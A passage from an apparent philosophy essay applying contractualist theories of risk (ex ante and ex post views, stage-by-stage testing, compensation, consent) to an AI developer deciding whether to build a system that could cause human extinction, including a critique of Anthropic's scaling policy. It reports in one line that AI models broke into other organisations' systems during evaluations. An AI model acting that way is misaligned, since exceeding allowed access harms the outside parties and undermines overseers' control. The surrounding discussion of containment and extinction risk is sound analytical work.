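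The developer might add that nobody can say for certain that Nadia would have survived. Steuwer, drawing on Hare's work, argues that if a chance process never took place, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out. If the rival's harms would have fallen at random, we can say only that she would very probably have lived. This doesn't weaken her complaint much, since she lost a 99.8 per cent chance of survival.

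Nadia's complaint is much stronger if the system was certain to kill her. Suppose that the careful developer's system will kill only the eight million people who have a certain heart implant, while the rival's would kill 16 million people at random. If Nadia has an implant, building raises her risk from 0.2 per cent to 100. For everyone without one, the risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points. On Steuwer's view, the developer must hold back even though twice as many people will then die, unless it can appeal to the numbers as an exceptional reason to override what it owes her. Frick's view has the same implication if the developer knows, or could reasonably find out, who has the implants. Hospitals keep records of them, so the developer could hardly claim not to know, and it should look for a way to protect those patients before it releases anything.

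## When everyone would die together

Nadia could complain that the careful developer's system killed her while millions of other people lived because of it. But in the running example, AI kills either everyone or no one, so no one benefits from a system that kills others. This makes extinction a *shared risk*, and the ex ante and ex post views disagree far less about shared risks.

### The gas over California

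Steuwer shows this by adding a case to Otsuka's Dust, Wheel and Guns. The government can stop the comet by releasing a gas that will drift over California. The gas has a one in 40 million chance of reacting with another substance and becoming toxic, which would kill all 40 million Californians. Otherwise, it will harm nobody. Under the alternative, as before, Bob Johnson loses his leg.

Each Californian's risk is the same as in Wheel. But in Wheel "the Californian who fares worst" was certain to die, so an ex post contractualist could give that person a complaint of 100 against Bob's 20. With the gas, all Californians share the same fate. Whoever fares worst has only a one in 40 million chance of dying, so their complaint is 0.0000025, the same as that of any Californian we could name. The two views differ when an outcome has winners and losers and we can't yet tell who they will be. Here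 no outcome has both, so the complaints are the same on both views, and both imply that we should save Bob's leg.

Steuwer thinks this counts against the ex post view, because discounting now conflicts with the principle that we should treat cases with the same expected number of deaths alike. Wheel, Guns and the gas case each have one expected death. If Bob must lose his leg in Wheel, the principle implies that he must also lose it to prevent the release of the gas, but discounting makes every complaint against the gas trivial.

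An ex post contractualist could try to keep both principles by multiplying each Californian's complaint by the number of people who share it, but this would again let enough football fans outweigh Jones. Perhaps we may add up small risks of death but not missed football matches, because they are different kinds of thing. Steuwer replies that an ex ante contractualist could then add up the risks in Wheel too, and would reach Otsuka's verdict without the ex post view.

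He concludes that ex post contractualists should permit the gas and give up equal treatment. But then they will sometimes sacrifice a statistical life to protect an identified person, as they accused Frick of doing.

### Three ex post verdicts on the careful developer

The choice between the careful developer and the rival is like the gas case, except that the risks are much larger and both options carry a risk of death. An ex post contractualist's verdict depends on how they treat a death that may not happen.

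If they discount the complaint, the person who fares worst has a complaint of 20 against holding back and 10 against building, so the developer may build. The ex ante view uses the same figures.

Reibetanz Moreau gives full weight only to guaranteed harms. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, reads her as departing from the ex ante view only when a harm is guaranteed. Neither AI system is certain to kill anyone, so on her view we again compare people's prospects, and that comparison favors building by 10 to 20.

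A contractualist might instead count any possible death at full strength, without discounting. Each side then has a complaint of 100, so this version neither rules out building nor supports it. Suikkanen could break the tie, since he also lets people complain about the danger they lived under, and that danger is greater if the rival builds.

Without such an addition, the undiscounted version is implausible. It would rank a joint pause with a 2 per cent risk no higher than the rival's system with a 20 per cent risk, because people might die either way. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives an everyday counterexample. A new flight path over a small island creates a tiny chance that a plane will crash and kill one of the islanders. If we didn't discount that death by its improbability, the islander's complaint would outweigh any amount of convenience to passengers.

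So none of these versions implies that the careful developer would be wrong to build if the only alternative is the rival's system. The ex post critics' strongest objection relied on a person who is sacrificed for the others, and there is no such person when everyone would die together.

### The people who would have survived the rival

A complaint remains, though. If the two systems' dangers are independent, there are four possibilities:

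| | Rival's system would have killed everyone | Rival's system would have killed no one |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer's system kills everyone** | 2% | 8% |
| **Careful developer's system kills no one** | 18% | 72% |

There is an 18 per cent chance that everyone lives because the careful developer built first, and an 8 per cent chance that everyone dies but would have lived if it had done nothing. In the remaining 74 per cent of cases, building makes no difference to who survives.

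The 8 per cent case is in one way worse than Nadia's. In hers, the developer could point to millions of people who were alive because it had acted. If the developer's system kills everyone and the rival's would have been harmless, building it has helped nobody, because all the good it might have done lies in outcomes that didn't occur.

Even so, pointing to the 18 per cent answers this complaint better than pointing to the survivors answered Nadia's, because each person now faces both the possible loss and the possible gain. If the developer builds, Ann has an 8 per cent chance of being killed by that decision and an 18 per cent chance of being saved by it. We can therefore weigh the two chances as we would if she were the only person in danger.

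Looking at the outcomes one at a time, as one of Steuwer's versions of the ex post view does, doesn't change this. Everybody has a claim to have the developer build in the 18 per cent, and an equally strong claim to have it hold back in the 8 per cent. The same people have the same thing at stake in both, so building is better whether or not we add their claims together. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't forbid building either, because with full information we would build in the 18 per cent and hold back in the 8.

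The two figures depend on how strongly the two dangers are correlated. If the careful developer's system would kill everyone only when the rival's would have too, the 8 per cent falls to zero and the 18 per cent falls to 10. If the two systems could never both be lethal, they rise to 10 and 20 per cent. The gap is always 10 percentage points because it equals the difference between the two systems' risks.

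A developer that was only slightly safer than its rival would therefore have a much weaker answer. If its system carried a 19 per cent risk and the two dangers were independent, the system would have a 16.2 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 15.2 per cent chance of killing everyone who would otherwise have lived.

#### Whether it matters who does the killing

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to stop another person from killing them. If they are right, the 8 per cent should get extra weight, because the developer itself would cause those deaths.

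Suppose a complaint against being killed by the developer is *k* times as strong as a complaint against being left to the rival. Building then has the weaker complaint against it only if:

8*k* < 18, which means *k* < 2.25

If the extra weight also applies to the 2 per cent of cases in which the rival would have killed the same people anyway, the condition becomes 10*k* < 20, or *k* < 2. So someone who thinks killing is three times as hard to justify (*k* = 3) should tell the developer not to build. For the developer with a 19 per cent risk, even a *k* of 1.1 would rule out building.

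Philosophers disagree about how much this should matter when the choice is about risk. Steuwer reports Nir Eyal's suggestion that the plan to send half of the airmen in the South Pacific on one-way missions was objectionable because their own commanders, not the enemy, would have been killing them. Steuwer disagrees. If saboteurs had left some of the planes short of fuel and the commanders could still call the flight back, he thinks letting it continue would be just as objectionable, even though the commanders would not be the killers.

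The standard examples of wrongful killing also set one person against others. You may not kill a hiker to stop a gunman from killing two climbers, and the hiker gains nothing from being killed. The careful developer is more like a surgeon treating an unconscious patient who has a 20 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 10 per cent chance of dying from it. If the patient dies from the operation, the surgeon has caused the death, but few of us would say the surgeon should have given that risk double weight. This makes it doubtful that *k* is as high as 2 here. But the comparison is imperfect, because the patient can't answer questions and most of the eight billion people can.

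### Eighty million deaths or a 1 per cent chance of extinction

The ex post view has stranger results when we compare a shared risk with a scattered one. Suppose a developer can release either of two systems, and each gives every person on Earth a 1 per cent risk of death:

| | Shared risk | Scattered risk |
|---|---|---|
| What may happen | A 1% chance that all eight billion people die | 80 million people, chosen at random, die for certain |
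| Each person's risk | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Complaint of whoever fares worst | 1 | 100 |

If only the risk of death matters, the ex ante view treats the two systems alike. An ex post contractualist who discounts will find the shared risk much easier to justify. If either system would bring each person a benefit worth 5 on the same scale, this contractualist would permit the system that risks extinction but forbid the one that would cause scattered deaths.

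This has some merit, because the gamble has a 99% chance of killing nobody, while the other system is sure to kill about as many people as the Second World War did. But many people think the gamble is worse. The world could recover from 80 million deaths, terrible as they would be, but not from extinction.

A further example makes the result look worse. Suppose engineers could add a safeguard that removed the 1 per cent risk of extinction but killed a million people chosen at random. Each person's risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.0125 per cent, and the expected number of deaths would fall from 80 million to one million. The ex ante view recommends the safeguard. An ex post contractualist who considers only the person who fares worst has to reject it, because the safeguard raises that person's complaint from 1 to 100.

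Steuwer finds this kind of implication troubling. He thinks it comes from considering one person's claim and overlooking that everybody would have the same claim if the worst happened. The state-by-state view does better because it lets us weigh the eight billion people who would die in the 1 per cent case against the million who would die in the 99 per cent case. But this requires adding their claims together, which Steuwer argues causes problems elsewhere.

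In his example, we can rescue a trapped miner, Anne, or cure a large number of sore throats. There is a tiny chance that Anne has already died. If she has, nobody has a claim to the rescue, so all the sore throats count. If there are enough of them, they outweigh Anne's life even after we discount them for how unlikely it is that she is dead.

A contractualist might object more strongly to extinction, without adding people together, on the grounds that dying in an extinction might be worse for each person than dying alone, since their children and everything they had worked for would go too. But that might raise the complaint only from 1 to 1.5 or 2, still far below 100. And once we include grief in people's prospects, even the ex ante view favours the gamble. If 80 million people died at random, someone with a hundred friends and relatives would have a 63 per cent chance of losing at least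 one of them, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to grieve. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than 80 million deaths probably needs a reason from outside contractualism, of the sort that Frick already allows.

### A small cut in the risk against certain deaths

Curran defends treating shared and scattered risks differently. Arthur must choose between saving ten dying patients and research into AI safety. If each of the 100 million people whom the research would protect faced the risk independently, about 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that saving them would have meant the deaths of about 50 other people.

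He can't say this if the risk is shared. There is no possible outcome in which fifty people die, and Arthur is almost certain that the research will save nobody. An ex post contractualist must therefore discount each citizen's complaint by 99.99995 per cent, and should side with the patients just as an ex ante contractualist would. Curran holds that "mathematical expectations are not normatively significant in and of themselves". They matter when they indicate what will probably happen, because that affects what we can say to the people we leave to die.

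Curran thinks the same reasoning applies when the starting risk is much higher, because it depends on how much we can change that risk. The decision to build changes the risk a great deal, but the developer's smaller decisions may not. Suppose a final week of checks would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, but would delay a new drug and so kill 100 patients whose names we know. By Curran's reasoning, we should skip the checks and save the patients, although the checks would save 8,000 lives in expectation.

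Francis argues for the opposite answer. He imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans who face certain death and saving eight million New Yorkers who face a one in 10,000 chance of all dying together. Choosing the New Yorkers would save 800 lives in expectation. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, because each New Yorker's complaint is small.

Francis begins with a scattered risk. A lottery will kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Saving Ted would surely be wrong, so a claim against a one in 10,000 risk of death must be able to count against a claim like his. But the strength of your claim shouldn't depend on whether other people share your danger or would die in the same outcome as you. Each New Yorker's claim must therefore still count when the risk is of a single disaster that would kill them all,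 and there are enough of these claims to outweigh the Texans'.

This argument assumes *partial aggregation*, the view that serious harms can add up to outweigh other serious harms, but headaches can never add up to outweigh a death. Francis and Curran disagree about whether a tiny risk of death is more like a death or a headache. Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Harry has to cross, even though a car might kill him, and Curran infers that his tiny risk is irrelevant next to the child's claim. But Francis can agree that Harry has to cross, because his risk could be relevant and still be outweighed. The example shows only that one such risk doesn't outweigh a child's life, not that eight million couldn't.

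Francis seems to have the stronger argument, but the position has an unwelcome implication. To avoid grounding every plane that might fall on an islander, Francis holds that a small risk of death can be added to similar risks but is too weak to exclude lesser harms from the comparison. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we give every Texan a migraine. On Francis's view, the migraines can together outweigh the death if there are enough Texans. Francis accepts this and points out that we already tolerate something similar, since making in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution that has very probably killed somebody.

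Partial aggregation would also help the developer where the ex ante view did not. Suppose again that building the AI would raise a dozen people's risk by 15 percentage points and lower everyone else's by 10. Since the complaints are of similar size, the billions of smaller ones could together outweigh the dozen larger ones. But the developer's justification would again depend on adding up complaints across people.

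### If the finished system is already lethal

Steuwer's objective view adds a complication, because a finished AI system may differ from the gas. Whether the gas will react is not settled in advance. But once training is over, it may already be settled whether releasing the system will kill everyone. As with the revolver whose cylinder has already stopped, the 10 per cent would then reflect only our ignorance.

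The objective view works differently here than in Dust, where we know that somebody is doomed but not who. In this case, releasing the system would kill either everyone or no one, and we don't know which. If the system is lethal, every person on Earth has a complaint of 100 against its release, and if it is safe, nobody has a complaint.

Steuwer thinks that what an agent may do depends on the evidence, so the developer has to weigh the two possibilities. If there is a 10 per cent chance that everybody has a complaint of 100, each person's discounted complaint is again 10, compared with 20 if the developer leaves the world to the rival. The objective view therefore doesn't overturn the case for release. But part of the risk now depends on facts that the developer could in principle discover. Some real chance may remain, because whether a system kills people can also depend on how they use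 it.

Suppose that whether a system is lethal is settled by the end of training, and that a perfect test could reveal it without letting the rival get ahead. The developer would release a safe system and withhold a lethal one. People would then die only if both its system and the rival's were lethal, and the probability of that is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. The test would prevent every case in which the developer kills people who would have survived the rival. Nobody has such a test, but one that caught half of all lethal systems and raised no false alarms would still cut everyone's risk from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

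## Testing each stage from training to release

A test that reveals a lethal system protects people only if the developer acts on the result. The careful developer has to start before it has any results, so the estimate that justified the project may be out of date by the time the system is ready. Two older examples suggest that even if the project was good for everyone when it started, that doesn't justify everything the developer does later.

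### Killing people by lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagines two dying patients, Y and Z. Y needs a heart and Z needs lungs, but the hospital has neither. The patients propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever doctors could save two or more patients with transplants but have no organs, a computer draws a number at random. The doctors then kill the person who holds it and share out the organs.

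Harris suggests that the scheme might prevent so many early deaths that everyone would have a better chance of reaching old age. Suppose that 4 per cent of people will die early unless they get a new organ, and that each donor can save four of them. By killing 1 per cent of the population, the doctors would cut each person's risk of an early death from 4 per cent to 1. The ex ante Pareto principle then implies that we should set up the lottery.

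Harris takes the proposal seriously. If we object that doctors must not kill the innocent, Y and Z reply that they are innocent too. Harris answers the fear of being chosen by pointing out that the chance might be smaller than that of dying on the roads. He thinks the most promising objection is that people have a right to defend themselves, but he finds it paradoxical to invoke that right against a scheme that improves each person's chance of a long life.

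Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agrees that it looks imprudent not to join, but he doubts that the scheme would work as promised. A glutton who can count on a new heart has less reason to look after his own. Eating sensibly would not lower anyone's chance of being drawn and might even raise it, because doctors have little use for damaged organs. People's health would get worse, and the lottery might increase deaths in the long run. If Singer is right, setting up the lottery isn't in everyone's interest even at the start, because people's prospects depend on how others will behave once it exists.

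But that objection is practical, and most people would still think the killing wrong if the scheme worked perfectly. They would say the same about the forced medical experiments that worried Scanlon. Suppose researchers drew one person in 10,000 by lot and killed them in experiments that lowered everyone else's risk of dying from disease by one percentage point. Before the draw, the experiments would lower each person's risk of death by about a hundred times as much as the lottery raised it.

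### Frick's test for each step

Frick answers that a plan can be good for everyone and still contain a step that nobody may take. In Suikkanen's statement of the decomposition test, a rule for a multi-stage activity is acceptable only if people can justify their actions at each stage to everyone at that time. James Lenman and Rahul Kumar have given similar answers.

The test clearly rules out the experiments. Before the draw, each person has a complaint of about 1 against giving them up and 0.01 against allowing them. After the draw, the person on the operating table has a complaint of about 100 against going ahead, while nobody else has a complaint of more than 1 against stopping. Even if the draw was in this person's interest, the experiment isn't, and the researchers cannot justify it by pointing to the draw.

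Frick's mass vaccination case passes the test. When we choose the vaccine, make it and inject it, every child still has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed. We learn which children it has failed only after the last injection. If we could identify them earlier, the verdict could change, as in Rüger's example of the repaired database.

The survival lottery is harder to rule out than the experiments. Once the computer has drawn a healthy man, A, he has a complaint of 100 against being killed, but each of the four patients who need his organs also has a complaint of 100 against being left to die. If we compare only their prospects, these complaints are tied, and a contractualist who breaks ties by counting people would tell the doctors to kill A. Dividing the plan into stages therefore doesn't protect A unless his complaint is stronger for some other reason.

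Scanlon's theory can supply an explanation, because his examples of reasons for rejecting a principle include lack of control over one's own body. The philosopher J. G. Hanink, quoted in Harris (1978), offers another. He argues that Y and Z cannot have A killed "without intentionally seeking A's death", whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. Harris had already given Y and Z the reply that they want only A's organs and would be delighted if artificial ones would do. Few people will find this reply convincing. But whichever explanation we accept provides most of the case against the lottery, and the decomposition test only makes us apply it at the moment of the killing.

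#### Plans that everyone would want

Critics can object that the test forbids plans everyone would want. In Rapoport's story of wartime airmen, drawing lots for one-way missions would have cut each pilot's risk of death from 75 per cent to 50 per cent. Steuwer admits that his objective version of the ex ante view would not by itself rule out the plan before a truly random draw. He therefore applies Frick's test when the pilots take off, because by then half of them are certain to die.

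Even then, the verdict depends on how we measure complaints. A pilot who has drawn a one-way mission faces certain death instead of a 75 per cent risk, so carrying on raises his risk by 25 percentage points. Going back to the usual orders would raise the risk of a pilot who has drawn a reprieve by 75 points. If we compare these increases, the plan passes even at take-off. It fails if we look instead at how badly off each option leaves someone, or if we give extra weight to making a person's death certain. If it fails, the commanders must return to orders under which three-quarters of the pilots will die, even though every pilot would have been better off, before the draw, with commanders who ignored the test.

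Steuwer also discusses a story, since debunked, that Churchill knew the Germans were about to bomb Coventry but let the raid happen to avoid revealing military intelligence. A policy of protecting that intelligence might have made everyone in Britain safer over the whole war. On the night of the raid, however, Churchill would have had to justify his silence to the people of Coventry. When the story came out, people took it as a grave accusation, which suggests that many judge such policies step by step. The philosopher Nir Eyal has nevertheless defended Churchill's supposed reasoning.

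The test also seems to conflict with Frick's own argument for the ex ante view. Someone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2, and would also sign her up for a survival lottery that worked. Frick can reply that contractualism judges what people do, and that the surgeon needs a reason to give A now. The ex ante view has always used people's prospects at the time of the act. A's prospects have changed since he got his number, so the test may add only a reminder to reassess them.

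I find no way for this reply to avoid the cost, however.

If people know that we will refuse to kill whoever is drawn, they cannot gain from the lottery, and each still has a 4 per cent risk of an early death instead of 1 per cent.

Automation also makes it unclear what counts as a step. Suppose a machine draws a number, kills the person it belongs to and delivers the organs, all at the press of one button. When the operator presses it, nobody knows who will die, and afterwards there is no further human act to justify. But it would be strange if automating the lottery made it right. The sensible response is to judge the machine's steps as if the operator were taking them. The same applies to a developer whose software automatically releases a system once training ends.

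In the title of her article *Should Contractualists Decompose?*, Kerah Gordon-Solmon asks whether contractualists should use such a test. Queen's University describes the article as a new solution, based on the core ideas behind contractualism, to the theory's trouble with conflicts over substantial risks and benefits. Those ideas seem to conflict here, because our wish to do what is best for each person favours joining the lottery, while our wish to be able to face each person as we act favours sparing A.

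### Five stages of an AI project

The careful developer's project differs from the lottery because everyone shares the danger, so no later stage singles out a victim. Only the estimate of the risk changes between stages, and it changes for everyone at once. If continuing becomes more dangerous than stopping, everyone has reason to want the developer to stop, including those who were glad it started. The objection about plans that everyone would want is therefore much weaker here.

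Suppose the developer raises money, trains the system, evaluates it, uses it internally for research and finally releases it. Before each stage, it has to compare carrying on with stopping, using what it knows by then. It starts with the usual estimates of 10 per cent for its own system and 20 for the rival's. The evaluation might then lead to any of these results:

| Evaluation result | Risk if the developer releases | Risk if it stops and the rival builds | Does release pass? |
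|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Somewhat worse | 15% | 20% | Yes |
| Much worse | 30% | 20% | No |
| Much worse, and the rival's system probably has the same fault | 30% | 40% | Only if no better option exists |

At 15 per cent, release still lowers everyone's risk by 5 percentage points, but no longer halves it. At 30 per cent, release would raise everyone's risk by 10 percentage points. The original justification would then no longer hold, even if the project was in everyone's interest when it began.

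Finding a fault strengthens the case for a pause. It may also tempt the developer to keep going, as the last row shows, because a fault in one system is some evidence of a fault in the other if the two companies use similar methods. But if a successful pause would leave a 2 per cent risk, pressing for one is now better than release whenever it has more than about a 26 per cent chance of success, compared with 56 per cent at the start. The developer could improve that chance by showing the rival and both governments what it had found.

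The developer cannot wait until release to decide whether to stop. A system capable of killing everyone might be able to do so from the developer's own computers. If 6 of the original 10 points of risk came from internal use, a developer that first checked just before release would have exposed everyone to more than half the risk. Testing can be dangerous too, as Anthropic found when its models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. Before it starts testing, the developer therefore needs a reason to think its containment will hold, and it needs much better evidence before it starts using the system.

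### Starting a project that may have to stop

The option to stop can make the first step easier to justify. Suppose that, when the project begins, there is a 20 per cent chance that evaluation will put the risk at 30 per cent and an 80 per cent chance that it will put it at 5. The average is 10 per cent, which is everyone's risk if the developer will release the system whatever it finds. If it will stop after a bad result and leave the field to the rival, the risk is:

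(0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 5) = 8 per cent

So a reliable promise to stop lowers everyone's risk by 2 points, provided that stopping leaves the rival no more dangerous than before.

But the project may already have made the rival hurry. Suppose that it has raised the risk from the rival's system to 30 per cent. Stopping after a bad result is then no safer than releasing, and everyone's risk at the start is back to 10 per cent. That still beats the 20 per cent they would face if the developer had never begun, but only because a bad result is unlikely. If *s* is the chance of a bad result, starting is better for everyone only when:

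30*s* + 5(1 − *s*) < 20, which means *s* < 60 per cent

A weak company that will probably have to give up should therefore stay out, since its main effect may be to hurry the others.

If the project had raised the rival's risk to 35 per cent, releasing a system with a 30 per cent risk would pass the test at the final stage, but everyone's risk would be 10 percentage points higher than if the project had never started. Passing at each stage is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The developer also has to count the effects of starting the project that it cannot later undo.

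A developer that has spent heavily may be unable to stop. By the time it evaluates the system, it may owe lenders money, customers may be waiting, and its staff may hold shares whose value depends on the release. Their losses would give them real complaints against cancelling it, but weak ones compared with everyone's complaint against a ten-point rise in their risk of death. The greater danger is that these pressures will lead the company to explain away the bad result.

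Suppose a more speculative project has a 60 per cent chance of producing a system with a 50 per cent risk, and a 40 per cent chance of producing one with a 5 per cent risk. If the developer is sure to stop after a bad result, everyone's risk is 14 per cent, which is lower than the 20 per cent risk of standing aside. If it is sure to carry on, everyone's risk is 32 per cent. Let *t* be the chance that it would stop after a bad result. Everyone's risk in per cent is then 32 − 18*t*, so starting is better than standing aside only when *t* is above two-thirds. To justify the project, the developer therefore needs good evidence that it would stop, beyond showing that it could.

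### What a stopping rule must contain

A developer can supply some of that evidence by binding itself before it raises the money. At a minimum, its rule should settle these matters:

- **When to stop:** whenever carrying on would leave people at greater risk than another available option, including a pause.
- **When to check:** before testing, internal use and release, with the results that would halt the project written down beforehand.
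- **Who decides:** people who can see the private evidence and won't lose money if the project ends.
- **How to stop:** with enough money to survive the loss, and a plan to keep the unfinished system from thieves and buyers.

A fixed limit on the developer's own risk would not be enough. A limit of 10 per cent would block the release that carries a 15 per cent risk, even though that release makes everyone safer. Raising the limit to 30 per cent would allow releases that make everyone less safe.

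Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy makes its firmest promises depend on competitors. But suppose Anthropic were the careful developer and evaluation had put its system's risk at 30 per cent. Anthropic has promised to delay if no competitor is close, but the rival will soon have a system. It has also promised to delay if every close competitor can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but the rival's system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Anthropic could therefore release its system without breaking either promise, even though the release would raise everyone's risk by 10 percentage points.

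Anthropic's earlier promise had the opposite fault. It committed the company to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Nobody could give such assurance about a system with a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, so the promise would have blocked a release that lowered everyone's risk from 20 per cent to 15. Amodei therefore has a point that the company needed more flexibility. But Anthropic could have kept that flexibility and still promised never to release a system that the evidence showed to be more dangerous than leaving the field to its rivals.

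Anthropic might well stop anyway, since it can be more cautious than its promises require. But that leaves the decision to the company when it has the most to lose by stopping.

The company's recent practice is more encouraging on timing. It has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a model internally to help improve the next one, which is an important form of internal use. How much this protects people depends on what the company looks for during those days and whether a bad result would end the work. METR cannot halt a project, however critical its reviews are.

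The company's deals for computing power and its preparations to go public may be ordinary business, but they make stopping harder by giving it more to lose. Before it starts training a system that might prove lethal, the company should be able to show how it would pay its bills if it never released that system.

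## What is owed to people who did not agree and may be harmed

Suppose the careful developer has passed every test so far. It could not arrange a pause, the evidence supports its figures, everyone's prospects improve, and it rechecks those prospects before each stage. Eight billion people will still face a danger they never agreed to, and the system may injure some of them even if it doesn't kill everyone. The developer might owe them compensation afterwards, or a say beforehand.

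### Fifty cents now or $500,000 later

Contractualists have written little about compensation, and Scanlon has said he takes "no stand" on it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the ex ante view can't explain why we should compensate people properly when a justified risk harms them.

His example, borrowed from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people in the same position each have a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of being seriously injured by falling aircraft debris. A piece hits Jeb, and he loses his left arm. On the ex ante view, nobody wronged him by flying, because his risk was tiny. But most people would think somebody should compensate him.

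On the ex ante view, compensation is better than none, but only because it improves Jeb's prospects before the accident. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the lost arm. We could promise that sum to anyone the debris injures, or we could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents now and nothing later. Both policies have an expected value of 50 cents per person, so nobody could reject the second in favour of the first. If we raised the immediate payment to a dollar, people who went by expected value would prefer it. If Jeb then lost his arm, we could tell him that he had already received his dollar. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection*.

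He considers several replies:

- People would be afraid of ending up like Jeb with no help. But the risk is so small that a slightly larger payment now would make up for the fear.
- Most people dislike risk and would prefer the promise of $500,000. But at some price, perhaps $10,000, an ordinarily cautious person would take the money now. Paying everyone that much would cost $100 billion instead of about $5 million, but contractualists can't add up the costs to different payers, and each might pay only a little.
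- We could pay both the 50 cents and the $500,000. But a dollar now has the same expected value, so the problem returns.

A stronger reply is that we have a duty to help injured people whether or not anyone wronged them. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb ends up much worse off than we could easily have made him. If it requires help worth as much to him as $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They would then no longer have to ban flying, so the ex ante view would lose one of its main advantages.

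An ex ante contractualist could accept the generous version of the duty. Frick's decomposition test seems to require it, because we decide whether to help Jeb after the accident. By then he has a strong complaint against getting nothing, while each passenger has only a weak complaint against paying a few cents. We can't answer him by pointing to the dollar, just as the researchers couldn't justify killing their subject by pointing to the draw. The ex post view would become less restrictive, but only for harms that money can put right. So the callousness objection is strong against a view that considers only people's prospects when a policy begins, but much weaker against Frick's view.

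On the ex post view, the case for compensation is simpler. Jeb's complaint is about losing his arm, so we can justify air travel to him only if he receives enough to make his complaint weaker than that of people who would have to stop flying. But Endörfer doesn't think money can justify everything. Paying for the damage wouldn't justify firing a revolver at someone's legs with five of its six chambers loaded, because people can object to being treated that way. Compensation may also cost the payers too much, and nothing can compensate a person for dying. Endörfer accepts that if we could expect debris to kill someone, the ex post view would forbid flying unless a ban would impose a comparable burden on people. He suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over people's homes.

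### Compensation for harm from AI

Suppose the careful developer's system also has a one in a million chance of injuring each person as badly as the debris injured Jeb. We would expect about 8,000 injuries, and paying each victim $500,000 would cost $4 billion. Giving everyone on Earth 50 cents would cost the same. Few of the 8,000 would accept the argument, which the developer might make, that free use of a chatbot had already compensated them because it is worth more than 50 cents to most people. The developer should set aside the money for victims before release, since it may be bankrupt by the time they make their claims.

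After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. In one way this makes the risk harder to justify, because good compensation could reduce the complaint against a 10 per cent risk of losing an arm to almost nothing, but it can't reduce the complaint against a 10 per cent risk of death. However, the figure of 10 in the running example is already based on people losing their lives and getting nothing in return. Raising it because the developer can't pay would count the same loss twice. The rival couldn't compensate anyone either, so the complaint against holding back stays at 20.

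The lack of compensation matters more for the precautions the developer must take. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, but no court could make it pay for extinction. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer discusses, holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. We can compensate people for most other harms, but we can only make extinction less likely, so the developer should spend on prevention what it might otherwise have put into a compensation fund.

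The developer could also pay people in advance. If building leaves everyone safer than they would otherwise have been, it is unclear what the payment would be for. But the developer might have made the race more dangerous by entering it, as in the earlier example where everyone's risk rose from 8 per cent to 10. If we value a life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, the added risk comes to $20,000 per person. Paying eight billion people would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the world's annual economic output and far more than any company could pay.

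### Who decides about the operation

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery and rejects a comparison with Russian roulette. His patient has advanced heart disease and is considering a bypass. The patient may die on the operating table or gain many years of better health, but forgoing the operation carries a small risk of death each day, which accumulates. The right choice depends partly on how much risk the patient will tolerate and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

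In this comparison, the patient decides. A surgeon who thinks the operation is an excellent bet can recommend it but can't operate if the patient refuses. The careful developer is in the surgeon's position, but with eight billion patients who must all have the operation or all go without it.

If everyone had a patient's right to refuse, the developer could never build its system. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people. But if the developer didn't build, everyone would be exposed to the rival's system, which they hadn't agreed to either, so neither outcome could have everyone's consent.

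Contractualists can reply that an act may be justifiable to people who haven't consented to it. It helps to separate three things that "agreement" might mean:

- **Actual agreement:** a person says yes.
- **Having reason to agree:** a person would have good grounds for saying yes, whether or not anyone asks.
- **Being unable reasonably to reject:** a person has no objection strong enough to defeat a principle, given what the alternatives would do to other people.

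Whether someone has good reason to agree to something, or does agree, is a separate question from whether they could reasonably refuse it. A generous woman may have good reason to give a kidney to a stranger, but she could reasonably refuse. A man who hates sirens may never agree to let ambulances speed, but he can't reasonably reject a rule that saves many lives and might save his own.

Scanlon's test uses the last of the three, which has advantages over requiring everyone's actual agreement. If a principle needed that agreement, anyone could hold out for a payment, powerful people could demand better terms, and we could never justify anything to babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that contractualism can take account of future people because it doesn't depend on actual bargaining.

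Consent still matters within the test. A principle that let surgeons operate on unwilling patients whenever surgery would improve the patients' prospects would be easy to reject, because people have strong reasons to want control over their own bodies. It is harder to say how much control people can demand over a risk that nobody can accept or refuse alone.

Scanlon discusses a risk of this kind. City officials have to remove hazardous waste from a site near people's homes, and the work will release chemicals that damage the lungs of anyone directly exposed. Leaving the waste there would be far more dangerous, and the city can't evacuate everybody. The officials don't need each resident's consent, but they do have to fence off the site and warn people to stay indoors.

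The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which the warnings make some people curious enough to climb the fence, and more people are hurt than if the officials had worked in secret. Kumar thinks the officials should still give the warnings, because people have reason not to let officials hide important information from them on the grounds that the public can't be trusted to respond sensibly.

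A warning gives an individual much less protection against extinction from AI than against a danger they can avoid by staying indoors. People can protect themselves from extinction only by acting together, for example by voting for a pause. The developer therefore has to tell them about the danger early and clearly enough for them to organise. Anthropic's public statement in August about how much AI was speeding up its research was accurate, but not clear enough to meet this standard.

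### Risks we accept by living together

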